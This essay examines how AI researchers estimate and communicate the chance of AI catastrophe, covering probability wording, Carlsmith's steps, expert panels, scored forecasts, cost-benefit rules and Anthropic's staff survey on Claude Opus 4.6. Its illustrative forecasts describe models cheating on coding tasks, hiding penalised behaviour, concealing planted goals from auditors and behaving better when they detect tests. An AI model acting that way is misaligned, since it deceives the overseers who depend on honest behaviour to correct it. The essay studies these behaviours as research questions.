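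Gold argues that when Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI, most people assume it is an expert's estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the Covid pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and Hubinger only finished college in 2019. Gold accepts that rough probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but in public he wants researchers to leave out the number and explain how things could go wrong.

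Gold's complaint about Hubinger's age seems irrelevant, because thirty more years in computing wouldn't have given Hubinger any practice with superintelligence. But Gold is right about how people interpret the number.

Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, is more worried about the fear itself. In *The contagion of fear* (2026), he recalls that as a first-year student he and some friends ran into a computer lab full of humanities students and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed and pulled out cables, and some lost their term papers. When the friends admitted it was a prank, some students didn't believe them. Cantrill concludes that fear spread by experts travels much faster than any evidence that follows, and that the number of frightened experts then starts to look like evidence too.

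Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Cantrill's point about frightened experts is good, but leaving out the number wouldn't solve the problem. Coxon's sentence about AI killing us all by the end of the decade contains no probability, and it spread at least as well as Hubinger's 10%.

In a September 2026 Financial Times column, the economist Tim Harford suspects that exchanging p(doom) figures is a way to avoid serious conversations about how to regulate AI and prevent particular harms. He compares it to the work of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two critics of environmental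 doom-mongering likewise want people to examine the supposed paths to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the figures.

Two researchers who both say 10% may have different events in mind. One might worry that an AI will seize power and the other that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus, and they would want different precautions. So a number can't replace an account of what the researcher thinks could happen, but it can start the conversation if someone then asks what the 10% refers to.

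Using words instead of numbers creates a different problem, because people can agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different probabilities by it. Sherman Kent discovered this at the CIA after his office reported in March 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had argued over the wording and approved it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

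Kent drew up a table that gave each phrase a range of odds. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. David Wark later surveyed how people in intelligence work understood such phrases. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, he reported general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

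On Kent's scale of probability words, someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction should write that it will *almost certainly not* kill everyone, which would be a very poor warning. People choose words for risk partly by how bad the event is, so a listener can't tell whether "a serious risk" means that the event is likely or that it would be very bad.

Kent didn't always want numbers, though. He thought that analysts sometimes have to report a danger when they have no evidence for any particular odds, and that they should then call it "possible" without adding "serious" or "distinct". Gold could cite this in support of his own view.

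The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, rates probability and confidence separately, whereas Kent's table combines them. Its likelihood scale covers how probable an outcome is, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The panel's guidance generally reserves likelihoods for findings that scientists hold with high confidence, and by that standard nobody should give a likelihood for extinction by AI.

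That seems too strict for an individual researcher. "Possible" covers everything from one in a million to an even chance, and people deciding what to do about AI will want to know roughly where in that range her estimate falls. She can borrow the useful half of the IPCC's practice by saying "about 10%, with low confidence". In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't trying to stop safety advocates from using probabilities, but want the people who hear these numbers to know that no validated method produced them.

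### What to put in the statement

A probability should come with an event and a deadline, or it changes as people repeat it. Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% by 2036. Two weeks later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave the deadline as the next football World Cup and attributed the forecast to a whistleblower. It apparently combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's "end of the decade", which makes the danger sound far more immediate than Hubinger said.

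In the same article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". The article compares one group's estimate of 30.5% with the 0.38% from the persuasion tournament's superforecasters. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because the first estimate is for most of humanity dying by 2200 and the second is for everyone dying by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of at least a tenth of humanity dying at 2.1%.

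A researcher can show how firmly she holds an estimate by giving a range and explaining what it means. One useful convention is to give the range where she expects her estimate to be after another six months of work on the question. If she says 15% and expects to end up between 12% and 18%, she expects to learn little in that time that would change her estimate. If she expects to end up anywhere between 5% and 30%, one good argument could change it a lot.

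She should also give two versions of the estimate. Her independent impression is what she would believe from her own reasoning alone, and her all-things-considered view also gives weight to what others think. Anyone combining the opinions of twenty researchers should use their independent impressions, because combining their all-things-considered views would count the most famous researchers' opinions repeatedly. If there is only one researcher to ask, her all-things-considered view is the better one to use because it contains more information.

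In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) warns that his friends and colleagues are mostly people who worry about AI, and that this probably distorts his thinking. He also suspects that detailed stories about the future tend to be wrong. He tried to allow for both, but he gives only the adjusted probabilities, so a reader can't tell how large the allowance was. *Forecasting AI (Overview)* instead covers possible scenarios and the record of past catastrophes separately before combining them into an overall estimate.

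Finally, she should say what she has observed and what would change her mind. A complete statement might read like this (the researcher and her figures are invented):

> I think there is a 15% chance that by the end of 2040 AI systems will have permanently taken control away from people. I expect my estimate to be between 5% and 30% after six more months of work. I would say 25% on my own reasoning alone, but I've lowered my estimate because forecasters with good records give much lower ones. I have watched three models learn to hide a behaviour we were penalising, but I haven't seen a model try to gain power over people. If auditors can reliably find goals we've planted in models by the end of 2028, I'll lower my estimate to 8%. If they can't, I'll raise it to 20%.

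This takes under a minute to read aloud, and it gives a sceptic several things to question. He could ask to see the three models, or argue that she shouldn't have lowered her estimate because of the forecasters. He could also check her arithmetic. Under Carlsmith's averaging rule, her 15% is consistent with 8% and 20% only if she gives the auditors about a 42% chance of succeeding. If she thinks they will almost certainly fail, her estimate should already be close to 20%.

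### Splitting the claim into steps

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to break a worry about AI into separate claims. It lists six and gives each a probability, on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
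| Building a version that doesn't seek power will be much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Losing power in this way will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, the estimate Carlsmith soon more than doubled. He gives numbers because he thinks they are better than a phrase like "significant risk" for showing people where they disagree with him.

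Other researchers have put their own numbers on Carlsmith's premises. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, did so without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. He then decided that he had set the fourth premise too low and raised his estimate to about 4%. The main remaining difference was that he was more hopeful than Carlsmith about remedies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by multiplying 85%, 95% and 95% for three premises. The gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% would be hard to explain if each had given only a total. Because Soares estimated each premise separately, he can say that most of his hope for survival comes from powerful AI taking longer to arrive than he expects.

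Splitting a claim also lets a researcher rely on her own experience only where she has some. Someone who has spent years training models may know a lot about the third claim. But she has no special insight into the fifth, that governments would regain control after an accident, so she should probably ask someone else about it.

The main weakness is that multiplying many steps can make the total too low, because people are rarely comfortable saying 99%. Someone who should be practically certain of every step, but won't go above 90%, gets a total of 53% if she divides the argument into six steps and 35% if she divides the same argument into ten. She may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the early steps had come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while seeking power, a lot of other things would probably have gone wrong too, so the next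 step should look more likely than it does today. Carlsmith discusses both problems, and adds that his total is a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true.

The bias can also push the estimate of risk up. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fall into catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety takes six steps and the same cautious person gives each a 90% chance, she will put the chance of safety at 53% and of something worse at 47%.

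The way a researcher divides the question into steps can affect her estimate as much as what she knows. Carlsmith took a good precaution by adding an appendix that repeats the argument with fewer steps and reverses the claims so that they describe things going well. If a researcher gets 5% one way and 40% the other, she shouldn't publish either figure until she has found out which step causes the difference.

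### Asking a panel

Organisations that want more than one expert's opinion often use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone the others' answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. Because the answers are anonymous, junior researchers can disagree with eminent ones without confronting them directly.

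The 272 experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* worked this way, in three rounds in late 2025. They did not end up in agreement. IDM reports that each expert named three main concerns out of 24, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. This is a reassuring sign that the organisers didn't press them to agree.

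But experts in a Delphi study can move towards the group's view just to fit in. If ten people's estimates start between 1% and 40% and finish between 8% and 12%, they may have learned from each other's reasons, or they may just have disliked being the odd one out. The final estimates look like agreement among ten people, but they are much less independent than the first ones. Organisers should therefore publish the first round as well as the last, and record which argument led each person to change their estimate.

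Delphi studies usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear and other industrial risks, devised a way to give better judges more weight. He mixes the questions of interest with about ten or more "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. If she answers 20 seed questions, about 18 of the answers should fall inside her ranges. If only nine do, she is badly overconfident and gets almost no weight. If two experts' ranges each contain 18 answers, the expert with the narrower ranges gets more weight. Volcanologists have used the method to advise the authorities on Montserrat, where they could compare the experts' weights with the volcano's later activity.

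AI researchers could try this now, because Chen and colleagues' experiments on how training changes a model's behaviour would supply plenty of seed questions. An organiser could ask twenty alignment researchers to predict how often each retrained model will give the bad answer, score their predictions against the results, and then ask them how the next generation of models will behave.

Cooke's method works only as well as the seed questions resemble the real one. A volcanologist who judges small eruptions well has at least shown knowledge of the volcano in question. There are no seed questions about superintelligence, and weighting people's opinions about extinction by how well they predict GPT-4.1's behaviour could give the most weight to those who know GPT-4.1 best, even if they judge extinction risk poorly.

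### Writing predictions down and betting on them

Before each experiment, a researcher working alone can take a few minutes to write down what result would confirm her prediction and the probability she gives it. Without the note, she will find it easy to believe afterwards that she had expected the result all along.

Owain Evans and his colleagues guarded against hindsight bias before they published their work on emergent misalignment. They gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones hidden among others just as plausible, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. If Evans had simply announced that training on insecure code makes a model praise dictators, many people would probably have said it was obvious.

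Private predictions can mislead because the researcher chooses which ones to make and which to mention. Somebody who predicts forty results and later talks about only the best six can look brilliant. She may also pick experiments whose outcomes she mostly knows already. Publishing a dated list that includes the failures largely prevents selective reporting, but someone else needs to choose the questions to keep her from picking easy ones.

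Bets add a cost to being wrong and make both sides define their terms. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader disputed a claim about what AI safety researchers believe and offered to bet on it, then noticed that the two sides would first have to agree on who counts as an AI safety researcher. The dispute led to a survey instead, which was more useful than settling a bet.

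Bets work badly for distant events and worse for extinction, because a winner who predicted extinction could never collect. People have tried to solve this by paying that person in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The terms are weak evidence of either man's credence, because the bet also works as a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with credit card debt might gladly take that loan while feeling sure that the world will survive, and a lender might refuse it for reasons unrelated to AI, such as doubt that he would be repaid.

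### Forecasting smaller harms

People can score forecasts of accidents that kill fifty people, though nobody can score a forecast of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031, so we can start finding out well before 2050 whether their forecasts were too high or too low.

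The institute has also automated the process. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from four leading AI models and reports the median. The models search the web themselves and submit reasons and sources with their forecasts, and AIRO collects new forecasts every week, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The forecasts cover harms of many sizes, up to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 the models forecast a 0.47% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The institute's human experts had forecast a 2% chance by 2050.

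AI forecasters have become good at ordinary questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in a summer forecasting contest also open to people. They seem to be worse at questions about AI itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His latest example is the 5% chance they gave AI of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics this year. He also points out that nobody has tested whether AI can forecast events decades away.

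Faster progress alone wouldn't bring AIRO's figures close to Hubinger's. Each model's estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption of faster AI progress, at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. That would take 0.47% to about 0.7%. The rest of the gap must come from the models' predictions about what powerful AI will do and from Hubinger's later deadline. The four models' estimates aren't independent, but those for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so they aren't simply duplicates.

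The approach's main weakness is that we may learn little about large accidents from small ones. The forecasters in the institute's survey expected harm to come mostly from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A power cut that kills sixty people because an AI misread a sensor would count, but it wouldn't show that AI systems pursue goals of their own. A long run without accidents would also be only mildly comforting, because an AI that was hiding its goals would avoid causing any.

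Tighter definitions help with the first problem. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes betting questions that count a disaster only if the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and not if it was following an authorised person's orders. The most popular question had only 28 forecasters, and the others had fewer than 15, so the resulting odds were not much better than the opinion of a few enthusiasts.

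### From "alignment feels hard" to four forecasts

Suppose a researcher says alignment feels hard, and a more hopeful colleague asks what she expects to see. They trace the feeling to four of her beliefs: training rewards models for cheating, fixing the cheating in one place leaves it in others, people are bad at finding a model's hidden goals, and models behave better when they think someone is testing them. They turn each belief into a forecast and write down their probabilities (again, the figures are invented).

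| Forecast | Researcher | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, the strongest public model will cheat on at least 5% of 500 coding tasks that have no honest solution | 70% | 40% |
| By 31 December 2027, a model that has almost stopped cheating at coding after extra training will still cheat on at least 5% of a set of research tasks | 60% | 30% |
| By 31 December 2027, auditors who have two weeks with each of ten models will miss the planted goal in at least five | 65% | 45% |
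| By 30 June 2028, the strongest public model will cheat at least twice as often on tasks presented as a customer's real work as on the same tasks presented as tests | 55% | 35% |

They still have to define "strongest", which could mean the model with the highest score on a named index on a named day. They need a third person to choose the tasks and decide what counts as cheating, because each of them would be tempted to decide in their own favour. They also agree that a forecast is void if nobody runs the test.

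They dropped a fifth forecast, that some model will cheat on some task during 2027. It would have been easy to score and would have made them both look good, but both gave it 99%, so no result could have shown which of them understood alignment better.

They score the forecasts with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast probability. A lower score is better. If the model does cheat on at least 5% of the coding tasks, the researcher's 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while her colleague's 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't, she scores (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 and he scores 0.16. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

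The rule gives people no reason to exaggerate. If the researcher believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more alarming, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than if she had said 50%.

An onlooker who thought the two equally likely to be right can also update on the result. If the model cheats, the likelihood ratio is 70/40 = 1.75, which raises the onlooker's credence in the researcher's view from 50% to 64%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 30/60 = 0.5, and the credence falls to 33%. As with the persuasion tournament's questions, the onlooker shouldn't multiply the ratios from all four forecasts, because the results aren't independent.

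Four forecasts are also too few to show who is the better judge. If every question were like the first, all were independent, and the researcher's 70% were exactly right, she would still have only about a 65% chance of getting a better total than her colleague over four questions. She would need about 25 questions to raise that to 95%. A team that records one such forecast a fortnight would have that many in a year.

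### What a good record would leave open

If the researcher won clearly over 25 questions, her colleagues should take seriously her predictions about how the next model will behave. She would have shown that she knows which fixes last and which only move the problem elsewhere, which is much more than most people with strong opinions about alignment have shown.

But all of her forecasts are about systems that people can still check. Whoever planted the goals that the auditors looked for knew the right answers. With a superintelligence, nobody would know them, and goals that arose by accident might be harder or easier to find than planted ones. She could also be right about every model up to 2028 even if alignment is only at the steam-engine level of difficulty.

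If models stopped cheating in all these tests, her hopeful colleague would have real evidence for his view, but he couldn't claim too much from it either, because we would see the same result if the models had become better at recognising tests. The participants in the adversarial collaboration likewise expected that answering one of their best test questions would resolve almost none of their disagreement.

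Carlsmith's six steps give a rough idea of how much a good forecasting record could change a listener's estimate. The researcher's forecasts bear mostly on the third step, that building a safe system will be much harder than building an unsafe one that looks attractive. If her record persuaded a listener who accepts Carlsmith's numbers to raise that step from 40% to 60%, the listener's estimate of catastrophe by 2070 would rise from about 5% to about 8%. To raise the estimate much further, the listener would also have to increase the fourth or fifth step, which depend on what AI systems do with power and whether people can take it back.

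## What should a conviction change about safety priorities?

A listener whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 8% may have no reason to do anything differently. If she would fund alignment research at 8%, she would probably have funded it at 5%, and a ban on superintelligence that seemed too drastic to her at 5% probably still does. Whether to act on a claim depends not only on how likely it is but also on the action's drawbacks and what it would achieve, which is why people buy fire insurance even though most of them are confident that their house won't burn down.

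### When a precaution is worth its cost

A common rule for such decisions compares a precaution's expected benefit with its cost. The precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of that probability the precaution removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is what the precaution costs.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, roughly ten years of the world's economic output, and a precaution would remove 1% of the risk. If the precaution costs $1 trillion, it is worth taking only if p, the probability of the catastrophe without it, is above 10%. If it costs $10 billion, enough to pay 10,000 researchers $1 million each, p only has to be above 0.1%.

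In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If the two groups disagreed only about p, they should judge precautions that remove 1% of the risk as follows.

| Cost of the precaution | p has to be above | Sceptics (0.12%) | Concerned group (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it |
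| 0.1 | 1% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 1 | 10% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 5 | 50% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Both groups should take the cheapest precaution and reject the most expensive one, even though one group thinks catastrophe is more than 160 times as likely as the other does. A researcher's conviction matters only for precautions whose cost is near the most the listener would accept. Raising the listener's estimate from 5% to 8% changes the answer only for precautions that cost between 0.5 and 0.8 units.

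Nobody knows these numbers for real precautions, but it is often possible to tell the cheap ones from the expensive ones. Companies can report incidents, give outside evaluators access to their models and guard those models against theft for a tiny fraction of what a catastrophe would cost. These measures also help against ordinary hacking, so they would be worth something even if p were zero. The case for a ban on superintelligence depends much more on p, because a ban would give up whatever good superintelligence could do. When the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described an open letter calling for such a ban, more than 50,000 people had signed it. They wanted the ban to last until the public supports building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

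A conviction that alignment is hard should change both p and r. People argue mostly about p, but r can matter just as much. The figures below are invented, and the levels of difficulty come from Olah.

| How hard alignment is | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the risk that more research removes | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points |
| Apollo program | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
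| P versus NP | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06 points |

Someone who moves from the second row to the third should be three times as worried, but should expect extra research to do only about a seventeenth as much good. She has less reason to fund alignment research and more reason to try to stop companies from building superintelligence. So the belief that alignment is hard supports more research only up to a point. A researcher who thinks the problem is nearly hopeless should say so, because listeners who hear only that it is hard may conclude that it needs more research.

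### Small chances, lost benefits and other harms

A well-known problem with the rule is that it can justify almost anything if L is large enough. A stranger could say that unless you give him your wallet, he will one day build an AI that kills a trillion people. You would think this extremely unlikely, but he can raise the number of victims until the rule requires you to hand it over. Someone who counts every person who might ever live could defend any AI policy in the same way.

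That is a good reason to distrust arguments that combine a tiny p with a huge L. But the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800, and few people would board an airliner with that chance of crashing. The cheapest precaution in the table also passes at 0.12% without counting any future generations. I think tiny numbers are more of a problem for r. If a project would remove at most a billionth of the risk, it is hard to be sure it wouldn't add a billionth instead, for instance by giving companies an idea for making AI more capable.

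Precautions can also lead to deaths by delaying AI that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. To save that many of the 8 billion people alive today on average, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.0075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce it by 0.375 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that a year of extra safety work would do that, but someone who puts it at 0.12% couldn't, because the required reduction is larger than the whole risk.

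Delay could even increase the risk if it held back careful companies and let a careless one take the lead. In that case r is negative, and a higher p makes the delay look worse.

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported testing this in experiments with about 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is reassuring about the public, but organisations with fixed budgets still face a trade-off. If a regulator moves five of its twenty investigators from AI-assisted fraud to superintelligence, it will catch fewer fraudsters. The rule accounts for this if C includes what those five people would otherwise have achieved, though advocates for a new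 priority rarely count it.

### Choosing what to study

A researcher deciding what to work on needs less evidence than a government deciding what to forbid. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory as true from working on it to see where it leads, which he called pursuit. He thought scientists could reasonably pursue a young theory that was making quick progress even if an older one was still more believable.

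When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began studying stomach ulcers, most doctors thought the main cause was excess acid, often brought on by stress. Researchers had largely abandoned the idea of a bacterial cause in the 1950s. Fleisher recalls in *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons* that Marshall eventually drank a broth of the bacteria to show that they cause stomach infections. He and Warren later won a Nobel Prize. Neither their colleagues' initial doubts nor their own decision to carry on had been unreasonable.

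Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, lists features that can make even an unlikely idea worth pursuing, such as being testable, suggesting new experiments and having a useful analogy with something better understood. None of these has to make the idea more likely to be true. By this standard, Hubinger's worry about training on long tasks is a good research topic even for someone who thinks he is probably wrong, because researchers can train small models on long tasks and look for hidden goals. A general feeling of dread is a much worse topic because it doesn't suggest what to work on.

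A field can also gain when its members follow different hunches, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990. Suppose 100 researchers can choose between two approaches to alignment. If they all work on the more promising one, it has a 60% chance of success. If 20 of them switch to the other approach, the first one's chance falls only to 58%, because the last few people weren't adding much, and the second has a 12% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is now

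1 − (0.42 × 0.88) = 63%.

The field does better even though 20 people are working on something that will probably fail. Nobody would switch to it if everyone chose the approach most likely to succeed. Stubbornness, ambition and odd convictions can therefore help a field, as long as they lead researchers to different approaches. They are less useful in alignment research if most people joined because they shared the same worry. In that case, a hopeful newcomer with an unfashionable idea may add more than another pessimist.

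Researchers often argue for their own approach with more confidence than the evidence supports. In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement and distinguishes it from belief. A researcher who endorses a theory commits to it and argues for it while working on it, though she may know that equally good colleagues disagree and that it could easily be false. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher answers the charge of insincerity by arguing that endorsement doesn't deceive anyone.

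That is plausible at a research seminar, where everybody knows that speakers champion their own ideas, but less so on television or in front of a minister, where listeners will assume that the researcher believes what she is saying. An alignment researcher may reasonably spend five years studying a danger that she thinks has a 15% chance of being real and arguing to her colleagues that it is important, but when she talks to people outside the field, she should tell them that she puts the chance at 15%.

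### Planning for several levels of difficulty

A company that builds AI has to choose a research programme without knowing how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a plan that covers three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

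Anthropic decided to spread its research over several directions rather than bet on one scenario. It expected this work to matter most in the intermediate scenario, for the same reason that extra research did the most good in the Apollo row above. If the pessimistic scenario turned out true, the company's job would be to collect evidence that safety methods don't work and persuade the world to stop.

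This part of the plan seems sensible because it doesn't depend on anyone's p(doom) being right. Research on finding hidden goals, for example, would be useful in every scenario. It could show that a model is safe, help fix one that isn't, or provide the evidence for stopping.

Anthropic can't hedge its decision to build more capable models in the same way. It argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable systems because many safety problems appear only there. That may well be right in an intermediate scenario, but in a pessimistic one every more capable model brings disaster closer, however varied the research programme is. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in 2023, when it warned that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

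The plan also depends on working out which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. So it said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't, but it didn't name a result that would be enough. It hoped researchers could eventually tell by looking inside models, which it thought would be "merely very difficult", while other approaches would be nearly impossible.

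A footnote shows a good way to use an intuition in a plan like this. Anthropic expected that within five years companies would use about 1,000 times as much computation to train their largest models, and it listed the facts behind this so that anyone could check them. It then said that forecasting human-level AI from this growth takes "informed intuition", and that most disagreement inside the company was about this step. A reader who rejects Anthropic's intuition can still use the facts to draw a different conclusion.

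### Asking the staff

Three years later, Anthropic had to rely on its staff's judgement to make a decision about a particular model. Its safety policy required extra safeguards for any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had ruled this out for earlier models because they failed most of the research tasks it gave them, which such a researcher should be able to do.

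By February 2026 this no longer worked, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. On another set of tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, just above the 0.6 below which Anthropic had said it could rule out a model having reached the threshold. The tests could no longer rule out that the model could do a researcher's job for months on end, although passing them didn't prove it could.

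According to the model's system card, Anthropic instead asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could do it already. Some of those five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 of 16.

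In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but finds that this survey, which Anthropic used to argue the point, doesn't establish it. The least worried answer available to employees was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16.

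The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring answer. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic contacted only the people who had given worrying answers, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the eleven others had misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though METR had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

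METR reached its own conclusion mainly from other evidence. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR was not fully independent, though, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

The staff had used the model in their own work and had seen where it failed. Several noticed that it struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, which an outsider with only test scores might have missed. But they were asked what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet, and they'd had little chance to learn how to judge that. Even their estimates of how much more productive the model made them in their own jobs varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread may be real, because their jobs differ, but METR's earlier trial had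 shown that programmers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up at all.

The staff also shared an employer with a large stake in the answer. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned of groupthink and professional pressure but didn't expect this model to be dangerous.

A better survey wouldn't cost much. METR recommends asking more people, using neutral wording and letting respondents give any percentage. Anthropic could also have scored the answers. The question had a three-month horizon, so by May 2026 the company could have checked whether anyone had got the model to do an entry-level researcher's job. If it kept each employee's answers across models, it would learn whose judgement to trust.

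Vague questions remain a problem even then. After Anthropic published a staff-reported productivity figure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed what a fourfold gain could mean. One reading is that AI is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. An employee who writes code four times as fast but spends half the week in meetings gains much less than that.

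Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.6 depended less on the survey than this might suggest. Crossing the threshold would have required a certain level of security and a detailed report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. The model already had the security, and Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on a subjective judgement. In July 2026 it took a similar approach to weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company applied the safeguards anyway and noted that the exact answer matters less once they are in place.

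This approach works well for acting on an uncertain judgement when the safeguard is cheap, but not when crossing the threshold would mean halting a training run or delaying a product for a year. Those are also the cases in which a company has most to gain from a reassuring answer, so it should also ask people outside the company.

### What employees asked a government to do

A company convinced that it should slow down may still not do so. Each company might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but it gains by going faster whatever its rivals do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI risk, points out that OpenAI's own safety framework reflects it by letting the company relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

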